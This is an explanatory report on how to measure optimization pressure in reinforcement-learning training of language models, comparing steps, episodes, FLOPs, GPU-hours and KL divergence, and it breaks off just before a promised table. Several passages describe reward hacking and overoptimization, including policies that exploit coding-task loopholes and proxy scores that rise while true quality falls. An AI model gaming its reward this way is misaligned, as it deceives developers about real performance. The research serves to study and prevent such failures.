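# Training steps and compute as measures of optimization pressure across training runs and model sizes

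## What optimization pressure means and what a training run counts

"Optimization pressure" is an informal term for how strongly training has pushed a model toward a higher score on some objective. It matters most when the objective is a stand-in for something else. For example, chatbot developers want helpful answers, but nobody can write helpfulness down as a formula, so they often train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then train the chatbot to score well with it. A moderate amount of this training tends to improve the chatbot, but a large amount can make it worse even as its score keeps rising. Comparing two training runs, or warning that one has gone too far, therefore requires a way to measure the pressure applied. Obvious candidates, which are logged in every run, include the number of updates, the number of answers sampled, and the computation in FLOPs (floating-point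 operations, the individual additions and multiplications), but it is much less clear that any of them measures optimization pressure.

### The training loop

The model being trained is called the *policy*. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over possible responses, which reinforcement learning changes. The training program draws a batch of prompts, samples one or more responses to each from the current policy, and gives every response a numerical score called the reward. An optimizer then adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses with better-than-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. The program repeats this cycle with the updated policy, often for hundreds of rounds.

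One sampled and scored response is an *episode*, or rollout. In older reinforcement learning, an episode was a long chain of actions, such as a whole game. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that for chatbots, the entire response usually counts as a single action with a single reward. When models use tools over many turns, an episode is again a long chain of actions, though the reward may still arrive only at the end. One update of the parameters is an *optimizer step*. A step may draw on sixteen episodes or several thousand, so the step count alone is not enough to work out how many episodes a run used.

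The policy generates its own training data, so the data change as the policy does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects this to reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing the task. A flaw in the scoring may be harmless at first because almost no response triggers it, but once a response does trigger it and scores well, the optimizer makes such responses more common.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

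For a mathematics problem or a programming task, a program can check the answer and issue the reward. For open-ended requests, developers commonly use a *reward model*, which learns from people's comparisons of pairs of responses to predict which response they will prefer. Both methods produce a *proxy reward*, the score that training raises, which may not reflect what the developers wanted. To check whether it does, an experimenter needs a second score, the *gold reward*, which represents the true objective and is not used in training. *Overoptimization* is the regime in which proxy reward keeps rising while gold reward falls. It resembles overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy really has become better at earning proxy reward, but that reward doesn't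 fully match the true objective.

Collecting gold reward from people is expensive because a single curve takes a very large number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model's score as the gold reward. The model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project for training GPT-3 to follow instructions. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one. They kept a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. Then they optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both scores during the optimization. In most experiments, the policy had 1.2 billion parameters.

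They optimized the proxy reward in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm that limits how far the policy moves in each round), mostly without an added penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, which involves no training. The policy generates n responses and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, so a larger n means stronger selection.

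Both methods gave the same general result. Averaged over many prompts, gold reward rises with proxy reward at first, then levels off and declines while proxy reward keeps rising. The decline is gentler with larger proxies. Scores on individual prompts are much less regular. Gao and colleagues print the winning responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the winner is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it is a sentence about a tornado being a cloud of swirling air, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With n = 30,000, the winning answer is a pothole, and the gold score is back up to 0.55.

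Gao and colleagues use a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judgment. They acknowledge that this design captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, and misses any gap between the labels and what people intend. They also worry that the reward models may share errors, in which case the gold score would miss some of the damage. But the design is cheap and repeatable, and researchers still use it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) compares proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

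The same pattern appears in newer models and with other kinds of reward. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained the open-weight model Qwen3-8B on medical questions, with a cheap language model checking each response against a written list of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested the model on a separate set of medical questions, with both the cheap judge and a stronger one grading the responses. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising, reaching 72% by step 600. Yang and colleagues argue that the cheap judge's leniency alone can't explain this, since a fixed bias would shift a curve up or down without changing its shape.

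Optimizing an imperfect proxy doesn't always make the true reward fall, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant. It scores every response wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested many pairs of true and proxy rewards in small artificial environments, such as grids that an agent walks across, and saw the true reward drop in 19.3% of their experiments. So if a run's gold reward never falls, we can't tell from the gold curve alone whether the run applied very little pressure or had a benign proxy.

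### What to put on the horizontal axis

Yang and colleagues' peak came at about step 240. Another team training a different model on the same medical criteria should start to worry at step 240 only if a step applies the same optimization pressure in both runs. More generally, two runs that have each taken 400 steps have not necessarily pushed their policies equally hard.

Training runs with equal step counts or equal compute may not have undergone equal optimization pressure. Doubling the learning rate, the factor that scales each update, generally moves the parameters further per step, and a larger batch bases each step on more data. Matching FLOPs instead of steps doesn't obviously help, because a policy with 8 billion parameters needs roughly eight times the arithmetic per token of one with 1 billion, so with equal compute it can train on only about an eighth as much text. *SimHack* (Deng,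 Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) provides direct evidence about steps. It trained models on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half the episodes exploited one. Among runs that started from the same initial policy, that step varied substantially with the order of the prompts, the number of rollouts or the learning rate.

An alternative is to ignore what went into the run and measure how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the trained policy $\pi$ from the initial policy $\pi_0$. For a single prompt with possible responses y,

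$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

To calculate the KL divergence, we sample many responses from the trained policy, take the logarithm of how many times more probable training has made each one, and average the results. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero.

Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, A and B, and the initial policy gives each of them half the time. Training raises A to 90%. Then

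$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

With the two policies swapped, the same formula gives 0.511. A true distance would be the same in both directions, so the common phrase "KL distance" is loose, as Lambert notes. Other amounts of training in the same example give:

| Trained policy's probability of A | Increase from 0.50 | KL divergence (nats) | Square root of KL |
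|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.14 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.082 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.368 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.637 | 0.80 |

Going from 0.60 to 0.70 doubles the shift in the policy but quadruples the KL divergence. The square root of the KL only doubles, which is why Gao and colleagues use the *root-KL distance*, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$. If A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0, the second column is also the gain in average reward, and it stays nearly proportional to d until the policy is close to certain. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar pattern in real training runs, with reward-model scores roughly linear in the square root of KL. The paper's explanation, which also applies to the table, is that for small changes to a policy, KL grows with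 the square of the change while reward grows in proportion to it.

Real prompts have too many possible responses to sum over, so a training program estimates KL by sampling responses from the trained policy and averaging the difference between the two models' log-probabilities for each one. The values can be much larger than those in the table. Bai and colleagues describe KL in their runs as typically below 100 nats. The formula for best-of-n, $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, gives about 6 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000.

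In the comments on Leo Gao's forum summary of the overoptimization paper, a reader asked why the team had chosen KL as the axis over episode count or model size. The reply was that they used KL mostly because earlier work had, and that KL also puts a hard limit on how much the model's outputs can change.

### What a good dose would have to do

In this report, *dose* means the amount of optimization a run has applied, whatever the unit. Researchers have not agreed on a unit. Karwowski and colleagues define optimization pressure as $e^{-\alpha}$, where α is the strength of regularization, which in one version is a bonus for acting randomly. This gives a scale from 0 to 1, and it works because in small environments they can solve for the policy that corresponds to each α. Someone who stops a language-model run at step 400 has not solved for such a policy and has no α to report. Aouad and colleagues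 treat a limit on KL as the constraint on pressure, and many training curves have steps on the horizontal axis. Three requirements help in judging these candidate units.

Two runs that apply the same dose of optimization to the same proxy should be at the same point on the gold curve, either both before the peak or both past it. Step counts meet this standard only loosely, even with every setting fixed, because Deng and colleagues found that repeated runs of a single recipe reached widespread cheating at different steps. KL gives consistent trends within one optimization method, but Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both while the gold score rises and while it falls, and they advise against using KL to compare methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without improving the proxy or gold score, and a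 small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very little KL.

The unit should also give the same value to runs that reach the same policy with different settings, such as half the learning rate and twice the steps. Raw step counts would double the value for the slower run, so few people would defend them across different learning rates. The open question is how far corrections for learning rate, batch size and other settings can fix this. Nats also need care. In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, KL grew roughly with the square of the step count, so four times the nats meant about twice the steps. On that evidence, d, the square root of KL, is easier to compare with a step count.

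Finally, researchers must be able to measure optimization pressure without the gold reward. Outside experiments, the gold reward is usually missing or too expensive to measure often. Yang and colleagues put the cost of their gold judge at 20 times that of the training judge, so they used it only for periodic checks. An independent measure is also needed to avoid circular reasoning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as what happens when optimization pressure increases too much. If researchers infer that pressure from the fall in gold reward, the statement is true by definition and explains nothing. Steps, episodes and FLOPs meet this requirement and are already in the logs. KL also meets it, but computing it requires running the initial model alongside the trained one. Proxy reward meets it too, and Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement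 learning and best-of-n look much more alike when plotted against proxy reward than against KL. But the scale of a proxy reward is specific to one reward model, which makes it awkward for comparing runs that trained against different ones.

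## Recording steps, episodes, tokens and compute for one run

A training log usually contains enough information to convert between steps, episodes, tokens and FLOPs. For example, a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, the size Gao and colleagues mostly used, might train for 400 optimizer steps on 512 episodes per step, with responses averaging 500 tokens.

| Quantity | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
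| Optimizer steps | from the log | 400 |
| Episodes | 400 × 512 | 204,800 |
| Tokens | 204,800 × 500 | 102.4 million |
| FLOPs | 8 × 1.2 billion × 102.4 million | 9.8 × 10¹⁷ |

The 8 is a standard approximation. Running one token through the model takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, so generating a response requires 2 per parameter per token. To train on the response, the program runs it through the model again (another 2), then works backward through the network to find how each parameter should change (about 4). *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the same total, with 2 for generation and 6 for training.

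This estimate omits the effect of sequence length on compute per token. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives formulas that account for the length of the prompt and response. The difference is small at 500 tokens but grows for long reasoning traces. The estimate also omits prompt tokens, which *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) includes in its counts. With 100-token prompts, the run above would process 600 tokens per episode instead of 500, which adds a fifth to the FLOPs.

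A reported "step" can also contain several parameter updates. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training runs of 200 steps, where each step samples 16 responses to each of 512 prompts. The trainer splits the prompts into minibatches of 128 and updates the policy after each one, so each logged step contains four parameter updates. The run therefore has 800 optimizer steps in the sense used here, and about 1.6 million episodes. If the 1.2-billion-parameter run split its batches the same way, it would have 1,600 optimizer steps but the same number of episodes, tokens and FLOPs.

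### What other models add

Many recipes run more than one model over each response. One such model is the reference model, a frozen copy of the initial policy used to penalize drift. It needs only a forward pass, which adds 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, so *sGPO* (2026) counts about 10 in total. Because overhead raises the effective compute, *sGPO* uses 12 when comparing training with plain generation. The FLOP total for a single run with a reference model could therefore be 0.98, 1.23 or 1.47 × 10¹⁸, depending on whether one counts 8, 10 or 12 FLOPs per parameter per token.

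A reward model adds 2 FLOPs per token for each of its parameters. In the worked run, the smallest of Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models (3 million parameters) would add less than 0.1% to the compute and the largest (3 billion) about 62%, even if the policy updates were identical. PPO usually also trains a value model, which predicts the reward that a partial response will eventually earn. A value model as large as the policy roughly doubles the compute. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a popular alternative, drops the value model and compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt.

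### Why the counts diverge

With everything held constant, the four counts are the same measurement in different units. Real runs don't hold everything constant.

Responses often get longer as a policy learns to reason at length. Suppose the average in the worked run rises steadily from 500 to 1,500 tokens. The run still has 400 steps and 204,800 episodes, but it now processes twice as many tokens, and more of them come late in the run. It reaches half its token total at about step 247, not step 200. A single figure for "tokens per episode" can also mislead because lengths are so skewed. *RollPacker* (2025) reports tasks where three-quarters of responses were shorter than about 1,100 tokens and the longest ran to 16,000. It is safer to log the actual token total.

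Filtering separates the tokens a policy generates from the tokens it trains on. In GRPO and its relatives, a response's contribution to the update depends on how its reward differs from the average for its prompt. If all 16 responses to a prompt are correct, or all are wrong, there is no difference and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient. Some programs drop these prompts, and some also sample new ones until the batch is full. *Reuse your FLOPs* handles this by counting separately,

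$$\text{FLOPs} = 2N D_{\text{sampled}} + 6N D_{\text{updated}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and the D's are token counts. If 40% of prompts in the worked run had uniform rewards, dropping them would cut the compute by 30%, while replacing them would raise it by 17%. Both versions would log 400 steps.

| Version of the 400-step run | FLOPs (× 10¹⁷) | Share spent on updates |
|---|---|---|
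| Policy only | 9.8 | 75% |
| With a reference model | 12.3 | 60% |
| With a 3-billion-parameter reward model | 16.0 | 46% |
| Policy only, 40% of prompts dropped | 6.9 | 64% |
| Policy only, 40% dropped and replaced | 11.5 | 64% |

The share of useless prompts also changes during training, since a policy tends to keep solving the prompts it has mastered. If these prompts stay in the batch, their zeros shrink the average that the optimizer acts on, so an unfiltered step may change the policy less than a filtered step of the same nominal size.

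GPU-hours differ most from the other counts because they depend on how fully the hardware is used. In the worked run, updates account for three-quarters of the FLOPs. But on the 32-GPU system that *RollPacker* profiles, the training stage took only 21–23% of the time and scoring the responses another 5–13%. Most of the rest is generation, which is slow because the GPU has to load the model's weights from memory for every token it produces. Each load can serve many responses at once, but it serves fewer as the shorter ones finish. GPUs that have finished all their responses then wait for the longest one.

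*TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the waste on a mathematics task and a database-query task, each on two sets of hardware. Idle GPUs and inefficient generation together took up 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each step. *BubbleSpec* (2026) reports that idle gaps took up more than 60% of generation time in some cases. Jacob and colleagues let idle GPUs start training on finished responses, but delayed the parameter update until every response was finished. This made runs up to 1.36 times as fast and cut GPU-hours by up to 26%. The algorithm did not change, so there is no reason to think the policy received less optimization.

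FLOPs therefore seem the better unit for studying what an algorithm does with its compute, and GPU-hours for estimating what it costs. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) uses FLOPs for this reason and describes wall-clock time as a noisier unit. However, the largest public study of reinforcement-learning compute uses GPU-hours.

### ScaleRL and the reward curve

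In October 2025, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, reported experiments totaling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning to solve mathematics problems. They wanted to predict how a long run would end from how it began. Every 100 steps they tested the policy on 1,000 prompts held out from training, with 16 responses to each, and they fitted the average pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

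$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here C is the compute spent so far and $R_C$ is the pass rate at that point. $R_0$ is the pass rate before training, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the policy has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how sharply the curve rises around that point.

ScaleRL, the recipe Khatri and colleagues recommend, had fitted values of A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 2,542 GPU-hours in its standard configuration. According to the formula, the policy has made 21% of its possible gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 79% at twice and almost 99% at ten times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

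For their largest run, the team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, by which point the policy had trained for 7,400 steps. The measured pass rates closely followed the extended curve. The fit gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the measured rates flattened near 0.65. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data, which looks impossible. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested an error margin of about 0.02 on the ceiling.

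The team then used the fitted constants to compare design choices. Some choices, such as how to average the loss over responses and how to normalize rewards, mainly changed efficiency, meaning how quickly a run approached its ceiling. Other choices changed the ceiling. In one early version of the recipe, computing the model's final layer at higher precision raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing responses of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised A from 0.610 to 0.645 but also more than quadrupled $C_{\text{mid}}$, so the run with longer responses was behind at first and ahead later.

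The distinction between efficiency and ceiling isn't entirely clear-cut. When Khatri and colleagues started from the finished recipe and reversed one choice at a time, nearly every version had the same ceiling within the margin of error, including the one without the precision fix. Whether a choice moves the ceiling evidently depends on the rest of the recipe. Some of the efficiency gain also comes from scheduling. Running generation and training continuously side by side, instead of in alternating phases, improved B substantially, which the team attributed to less idle time. That part of the improvement would disappear if compute were measured in FLOPs.

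### Why the curve does not give a dose

Compute predicts reward gain well, and within one recipe it is also a fairly safe measure of how much optimization a policy has received, because more compute means more of the same kind of update. It fails as a measure for comparing policies trained with different recipes, because the curve relating compute to reward gain has different constants for each recipe.

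The standard ScaleRL run uses 768 episodes per step. A version with a batch size of 2,048 has fitted constants A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 10,909. After 5,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 79% of its possible gain and the large-batch run 21%, so equal compute didn't put them at the same stage. Dividing each run's compute by its own $C_{\text{mid}}$ would line up their progress toward two different ceilings, but it would not measure how far either policy has moved from where it started.

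The curve also flattens while training continues. Between 25,000 and 50,000 GPU-hours, the standard curve rises by less than 1% of the total gain, although the optimizer applies as many updates as in all earlier training. Reward gain therefore barely reflects this late stretch, which is the part that matters for overoptimization.

In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, runs with smaller batches stopped improving early on outside benchmarks, even as their pass rate on held-out prompts from the training set kept rising. A curve fitted to the held-out pass rate would not have shown the stall. This isn't overoptimization as defined earlier, because the outside scores didn't necessarily fall.

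Finally, many runs are too short to fit the curve. Shen and colleagues trained chess-playing language models of several sizes and could fit the ceiling only for the 20-million-parameter ones. They estimated that the larger models would need about ten times as much reinforcement learning. Across the ten small runs, which differed in the amount of pretraining, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, so the constants depend on the initial policy as well as the recipe.

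### Fitting the same runs by steps and by GPU-hours

The C in the formula can be measured in units other than GPU-hours. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) fits the same curve using the number of generated responses. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested what difference the unit makes by fitting the same two runs twice, once against GPU-hours and once against logged steps. Both runs started from the open-weight model Qwen3-14B-Base. One trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. The team fitted the curves to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350 to check the predictions.

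The broad conclusions were the same whether compute was measured in steps or GPU-hours. Responses lengthened during training, so later steps took more GPU-hours, but total GPU-hours grew roughly as steps to some power p. Substituting this into the formula keeps its shape and multiplies B by p. Cheng and colleagues also fitted straight lines to the scores against the logarithm of compute. These lines were 1.3 to 1.5 times as steep in steps as in GPU-hours, which suggests a p of around 1.4. With that value, doubling the steps takes about 2.6 times the GPU-hours.

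The individual constants differ depending on whether the curve is fitted against GPU-hours or steps. For the mathematics run's scores on AIME 2025, a competition exam, B was 1.71 against GPU-hours and 3.05 against steps, a much bigger change than p can explain. For the mathematics-and-code run's scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the GPU-hour fit gave a ceiling of 0.485 and a midpoint of 8,930 GPU-hours, while the step fit gave a ceiling of 0.380 and a midpoint of step 57. The GPU-hour midpoint probably lies well beyond the end of the fitted data, since the mathematics run's first 200 steps took only a little over 4,000 GPU-hours. The same measurements therefore put the policy far short of halfway by the GPU-hour fit and well past halfway by the step fit. Cheng and colleagues caution that the fitted ceilings don't establish long-run limits.

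The mathematics-and-code run improved faster than the mathematics run on AIME 2024 by about the same ratio (1.7) in steps and in GPU-hours, which suggests that either unit can be used to rank runs. But a midpoint or exponent fitted to GPU-hours can't be applied to a log of steps. The agreement between units also depended on response length growing smoothly in both runs. Changing the length limit or starting to filter prompts partway through a run would break it.

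### Holding compute fixed

FLOPs are a good measure of optimization pressure only if two runs with equal FLOPs receive roughly equal optimization. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, July 2026) shows how much can vary between such runs. Wilhelm and Kao held total compute approximately constant and changed how a run divided it among generating responses, updating the policy and running the reward model. Their summary statistic, ρ, is the fraction of FLOPs used for updates, as in the last column of the table above.

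Wilhelm and Kao trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Frozen weights need less work in the backward pass, so Wilhelm and Kao replaced the usual 6 FLOPs per parameter with an adjusted figure that uses an assumed constant. They kept compute equal across sizes by reducing the number of steps in proportion to the increase in model size. A schedule of 140 steps for the smallest model becomes 70 for the middle one and 30 for the largest, an almost fivefold difference.

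The reward model also changes how compute is divided. With the 3-billion-parameter policy and rewards computed by simple rules, the runs with the highest training reward spent about 72% of their compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model scored the reasoning, the share was about 44%. It was lower because the reward model used part of the compute budget, and Wilhelm and Kao don't take it to mean that learned rewards require less learning.

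Wilhelm and Kao's evidence for a best division is weak. Across the reward systems, the best accuracies on two standard benchmarks, with 500 problems in total, ranged only from 0.698 to 0.714, and sampling error alone is about 0.02. When they tried to predict reward from ρ in their model-size experiments, a flat line did better than any of the curves. But the accounting doesn't depend on these results. You can't tell from a FLOP total alone how many updates a policy received, and they recommend publishing the FLOPs for generation, updates and reward models separately, along with ρ. The update FLOPs are more relevant for comparing optimization pressure, though they don't account for the learning rate or the batch size.

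### Policies that no optimizer step produced

All these counts require a policy to come from a particular point in a training run. SURGE, a method described in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, October 2026), instead creates a policy by combining two saved checkpoints from one run, with no further gradient steps. It subtracts the initial weights from both checkpoints to isolate what training changed, then splits the more accurate checkpoint's change into components ordered by size. It keeps the largest components and takes the remainder from the other checkpoint, which is chosen because it scores nearly as well with shorter responses. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the whole operation took about 40 seconds on one GPU.

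On AIME 2024, merging the checkpoints from steps 3,600 and 2,600 gave a policy with 54.17% accuracy, while the best of 19 checkpoints from the run itself scored 50.83%. With four responses to each of 30 problems, the difference is only four correct responses, which is weak evidence alone. The merged policy's results on all nine mathematics benchmarks are more persuasive. It beat both of its sources on every one, and beat the better source by 2.1 percentage points on average. Merging also raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model 0.9 points above its best checkpoint on one benchmark, using a setting the team had fixed beforehand. Ordinary blending of the two sets of weights didn't work. A blend about as far from the better checkpoint as the merged policy scored 47.5%, no better than the weaker source.

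A step count of 3,600 is reasonable for the merged policy as a record of compute, since both sources lie on one run and adding 2,600 would count the early training twice. It is misleading as a measure of optimization pressure, because the checkpoint at step 3,600 is a different policy and behaves differently. Steps and FLOPs describe the training that produced a set of weights, and the same training can produce two different policies. KL divergence doesn't have this problem, since it depends only on the initial policy and the finished one.

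Picking the best of 19 checkpoints, or trying several merges and keeping the highest scorer, is also a form of optimization, but training logs don't record it. It is much like best-of-n applied to whole policies instead of responses. If the score is the proxy reward, this selection adds pressure toward the proxy without changing the step count. A complete record of a run would therefore include how many checkpoints or merges the team evaluated and which score they used to choose among them.

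## Adjusting step counts for the learning rate

Doubling the learning rate moves the parameters roughly twice as far per update but leaves a run's steps, episodes, tokens and FLOPs unchanged. The obvious correction is to multiply the step count by the learning rate. How well this works depends mainly on whether successive updates push the policy in the same direction.

### Adding up the updates

Let $\theta_t$ be the policy's parameters after t steps, $\eta_t$ the learning rate, and $u_t$ the update that the optimizer computes before the learning rate scales it. Each step adds $\eta_t u_t$ to the parameters, so the total change over T steps is

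$$\theta_T - \theta_0 = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t u_t.$$

The *cumulative learning rate* is the same sum without the directions, $\Lambda_T = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t$. If the learning rate is constant, $\Lambda_T$ is the learning rate times the number of steps.

If every update has the same length and direction, the distance moved is proportional to Λ. If the directions are instead random, any two updates are almost exactly perpendicular in a model with millions of parameters. Their lengths then combine as in Pythagoras's theorem, so the distance is proportional to $\sqrt{\sum \eta_t^2}$, which is $\eta\sqrt{T}$ at a constant rate. The table compares three runs under both assumptions, with distances relative to the first run.

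| Steps | Learning rate | Cumulative learning rate | Distance if updates are aligned | Distance if updates are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 1 |
| 800 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1,600 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 | 1 |

Halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps needed to get equally far if the updates are aligned, and quadruples it if they are random.

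Real updates have both a consistent part and a random part. Suppose these have lengths $m$ and $\sigma$ in each update. After $T$ steps, the consistent parts have moved the policy by $m\eta T$ and the random parts by $\sigma\eta\sqrt{T}$, so the consistent movement is larger once $T$ exceeds $(\sigma/m)^2$. If the consistent part is a tenth as long as the random part, this happens after 100 steps. A long run can therefore move in a fairly straight line even though any two of its updates look unrelated.

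There is good evidence that this happens in reinforcement learning. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) saved checkpoints from runs on problems with checkable answers and fitted a straight line to each weight against the step count. In their main run, over 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 means a perfectly straight path. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. It also held with a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, ten times a typical value, although training became less stable and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped by about 30%.

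R² is a lenient test of linearity here, because a straight line fitted to a pure random walk gives an R² of about 0.44 on average, close to the roughly 0.4 that Wang and colleagues found for supervised fine-tuning. Their prediction test is more convincing. They drew a line through the weights at steps 0 and 300 and extended it without further training. The extrapolated policy's score on AIME 2024 kept improving until about step 900, which would be very unlikely if the weights were moving at random. This shows straight movement within one run, but not that a second run at half the learning rate would follow the same line at half the speed.

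### How Adam changes the size of an update

Most language-model training uses the optimizer Adam, or its variant AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. For each parameter, Adam computes

$$u = \frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon},$$

up to a sign, where $\hat m$ is a running average of the gradient, $\hat v$ is a running average of its square, and ε is a small constant, by default 10⁻⁸. If a parameter's gradient stays at 0.001, the update is almost exactly 1. If the gradient stays at 0.000001, the update is still 0.99. Plain gradient descent would make the second update a thousand times smaller than the first.

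A weak reward signal can therefore produce full-sized updates. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies a training method meant to slow the policy's loss of randomness by damping some gradients. In a toy problem with a single action, Adam with the default ε largely canceled the damping. A larger ε restored it but also shortened the steps. The same property of Adam means that the scale of the reward has little effect on optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxy rewards only after training, and argued that rescaling them beforehand would probably have changed nothing, because Adam's updates don't depend on the scale of the loss.

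Weak signals are usually noisy, which complicates Adam's effect. If ρ is the ratio of a gradient's mean to its standard deviation, a simple approximation puts the average update at $\rho/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ times the learning rate. This factor is 0.95 at ρ = 3 and 0.10 at ρ = 0.1. In the noisy case, each update is still about as long, but most of the movement cancels out over time. So once the reward stops providing useful information, the policy's consistent movement slows while Λ keeps growing at the same rate.

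Adam also adapts slowly. With a common setting, $\hat v$ averages over roughly the last thousand steps, which is longer than many reinforcement-learning runs. If gradients become ten times smaller halfway through a run, the updates shrink too, until the earlier, larger gradients fade from the average. Adam mostly cancels the dilution from prompts with uniform rewards if their share of the batch is constant, but if that share rises during training, later steps will be smaller than the learning rate suggests.

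### How KL grows with steps

The distance that matters for overoptimization is how far the policy's outputs have moved. For small parameter changes Δθ, a standard approximation, which *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses to bound the size of policy updates, is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the output probabilities respond to changes in each parameter. Because KL is quadratic in the size of the parameter change, moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples it, as in the earlier two-response example. At a constant learning rate, KL should therefore grow with the square of the step count if the updates are aligned, and in proportion to the step count if they are random. If a policy has reached 9 nats by step 200, it would reach 36 nats by step 400 with aligned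 updates and 18 with random ones.

In Gao and colleagues' unpenalized runs, KL followed the quadratic pattern, so d grew roughly linearly with steps, as aligned updates would predict. The approximation alone couldn't have guaranteed this, since it holds only for small changes. Gao and colleagues also relied on the pattern when they considered retraining the reward model partway through a run, assuming that the d covered in each stage adds up to the total. This is reasonable if the stages continue in one direction. With random updates, the KL values would add up instead.

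The relation fails when something limits how far the policy moves. In the same experiments, KL leveled off under a strong KL penalty while the step count, and therefore Λ, kept rising. PPO's limit on how far the policy moves in each round also slows KL growth. The experiments varied the reward model, the policy size and the penalty, but mostly kept PPO's default settings. They are evidence that d tracks steps, but they do not test whether doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the steps.

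### Collapse at a fixed cumulative learning rate

*Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, July 2026) is the most direct test of the learning rate. In asynchronous training, some GPUs generate responses with an older copy of the policy while others update the current one. Song and colleagues refreshed the older copy every S updates, so the training data could be up to S − 1 updates stale. They studied how S and the learning rate together determine whether and when a run collapses, meaning that the average reward on training responses drops abruptly and severely.

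The experiments trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems, and a program checked each final answer. Every update used 8 responses to each of 256 prompts, and the learning rate was constant with no warm-up. The runs covered every combination of three values of S and four learning rates, and the results were identical for both models. The table shows the number of updates at collapse.

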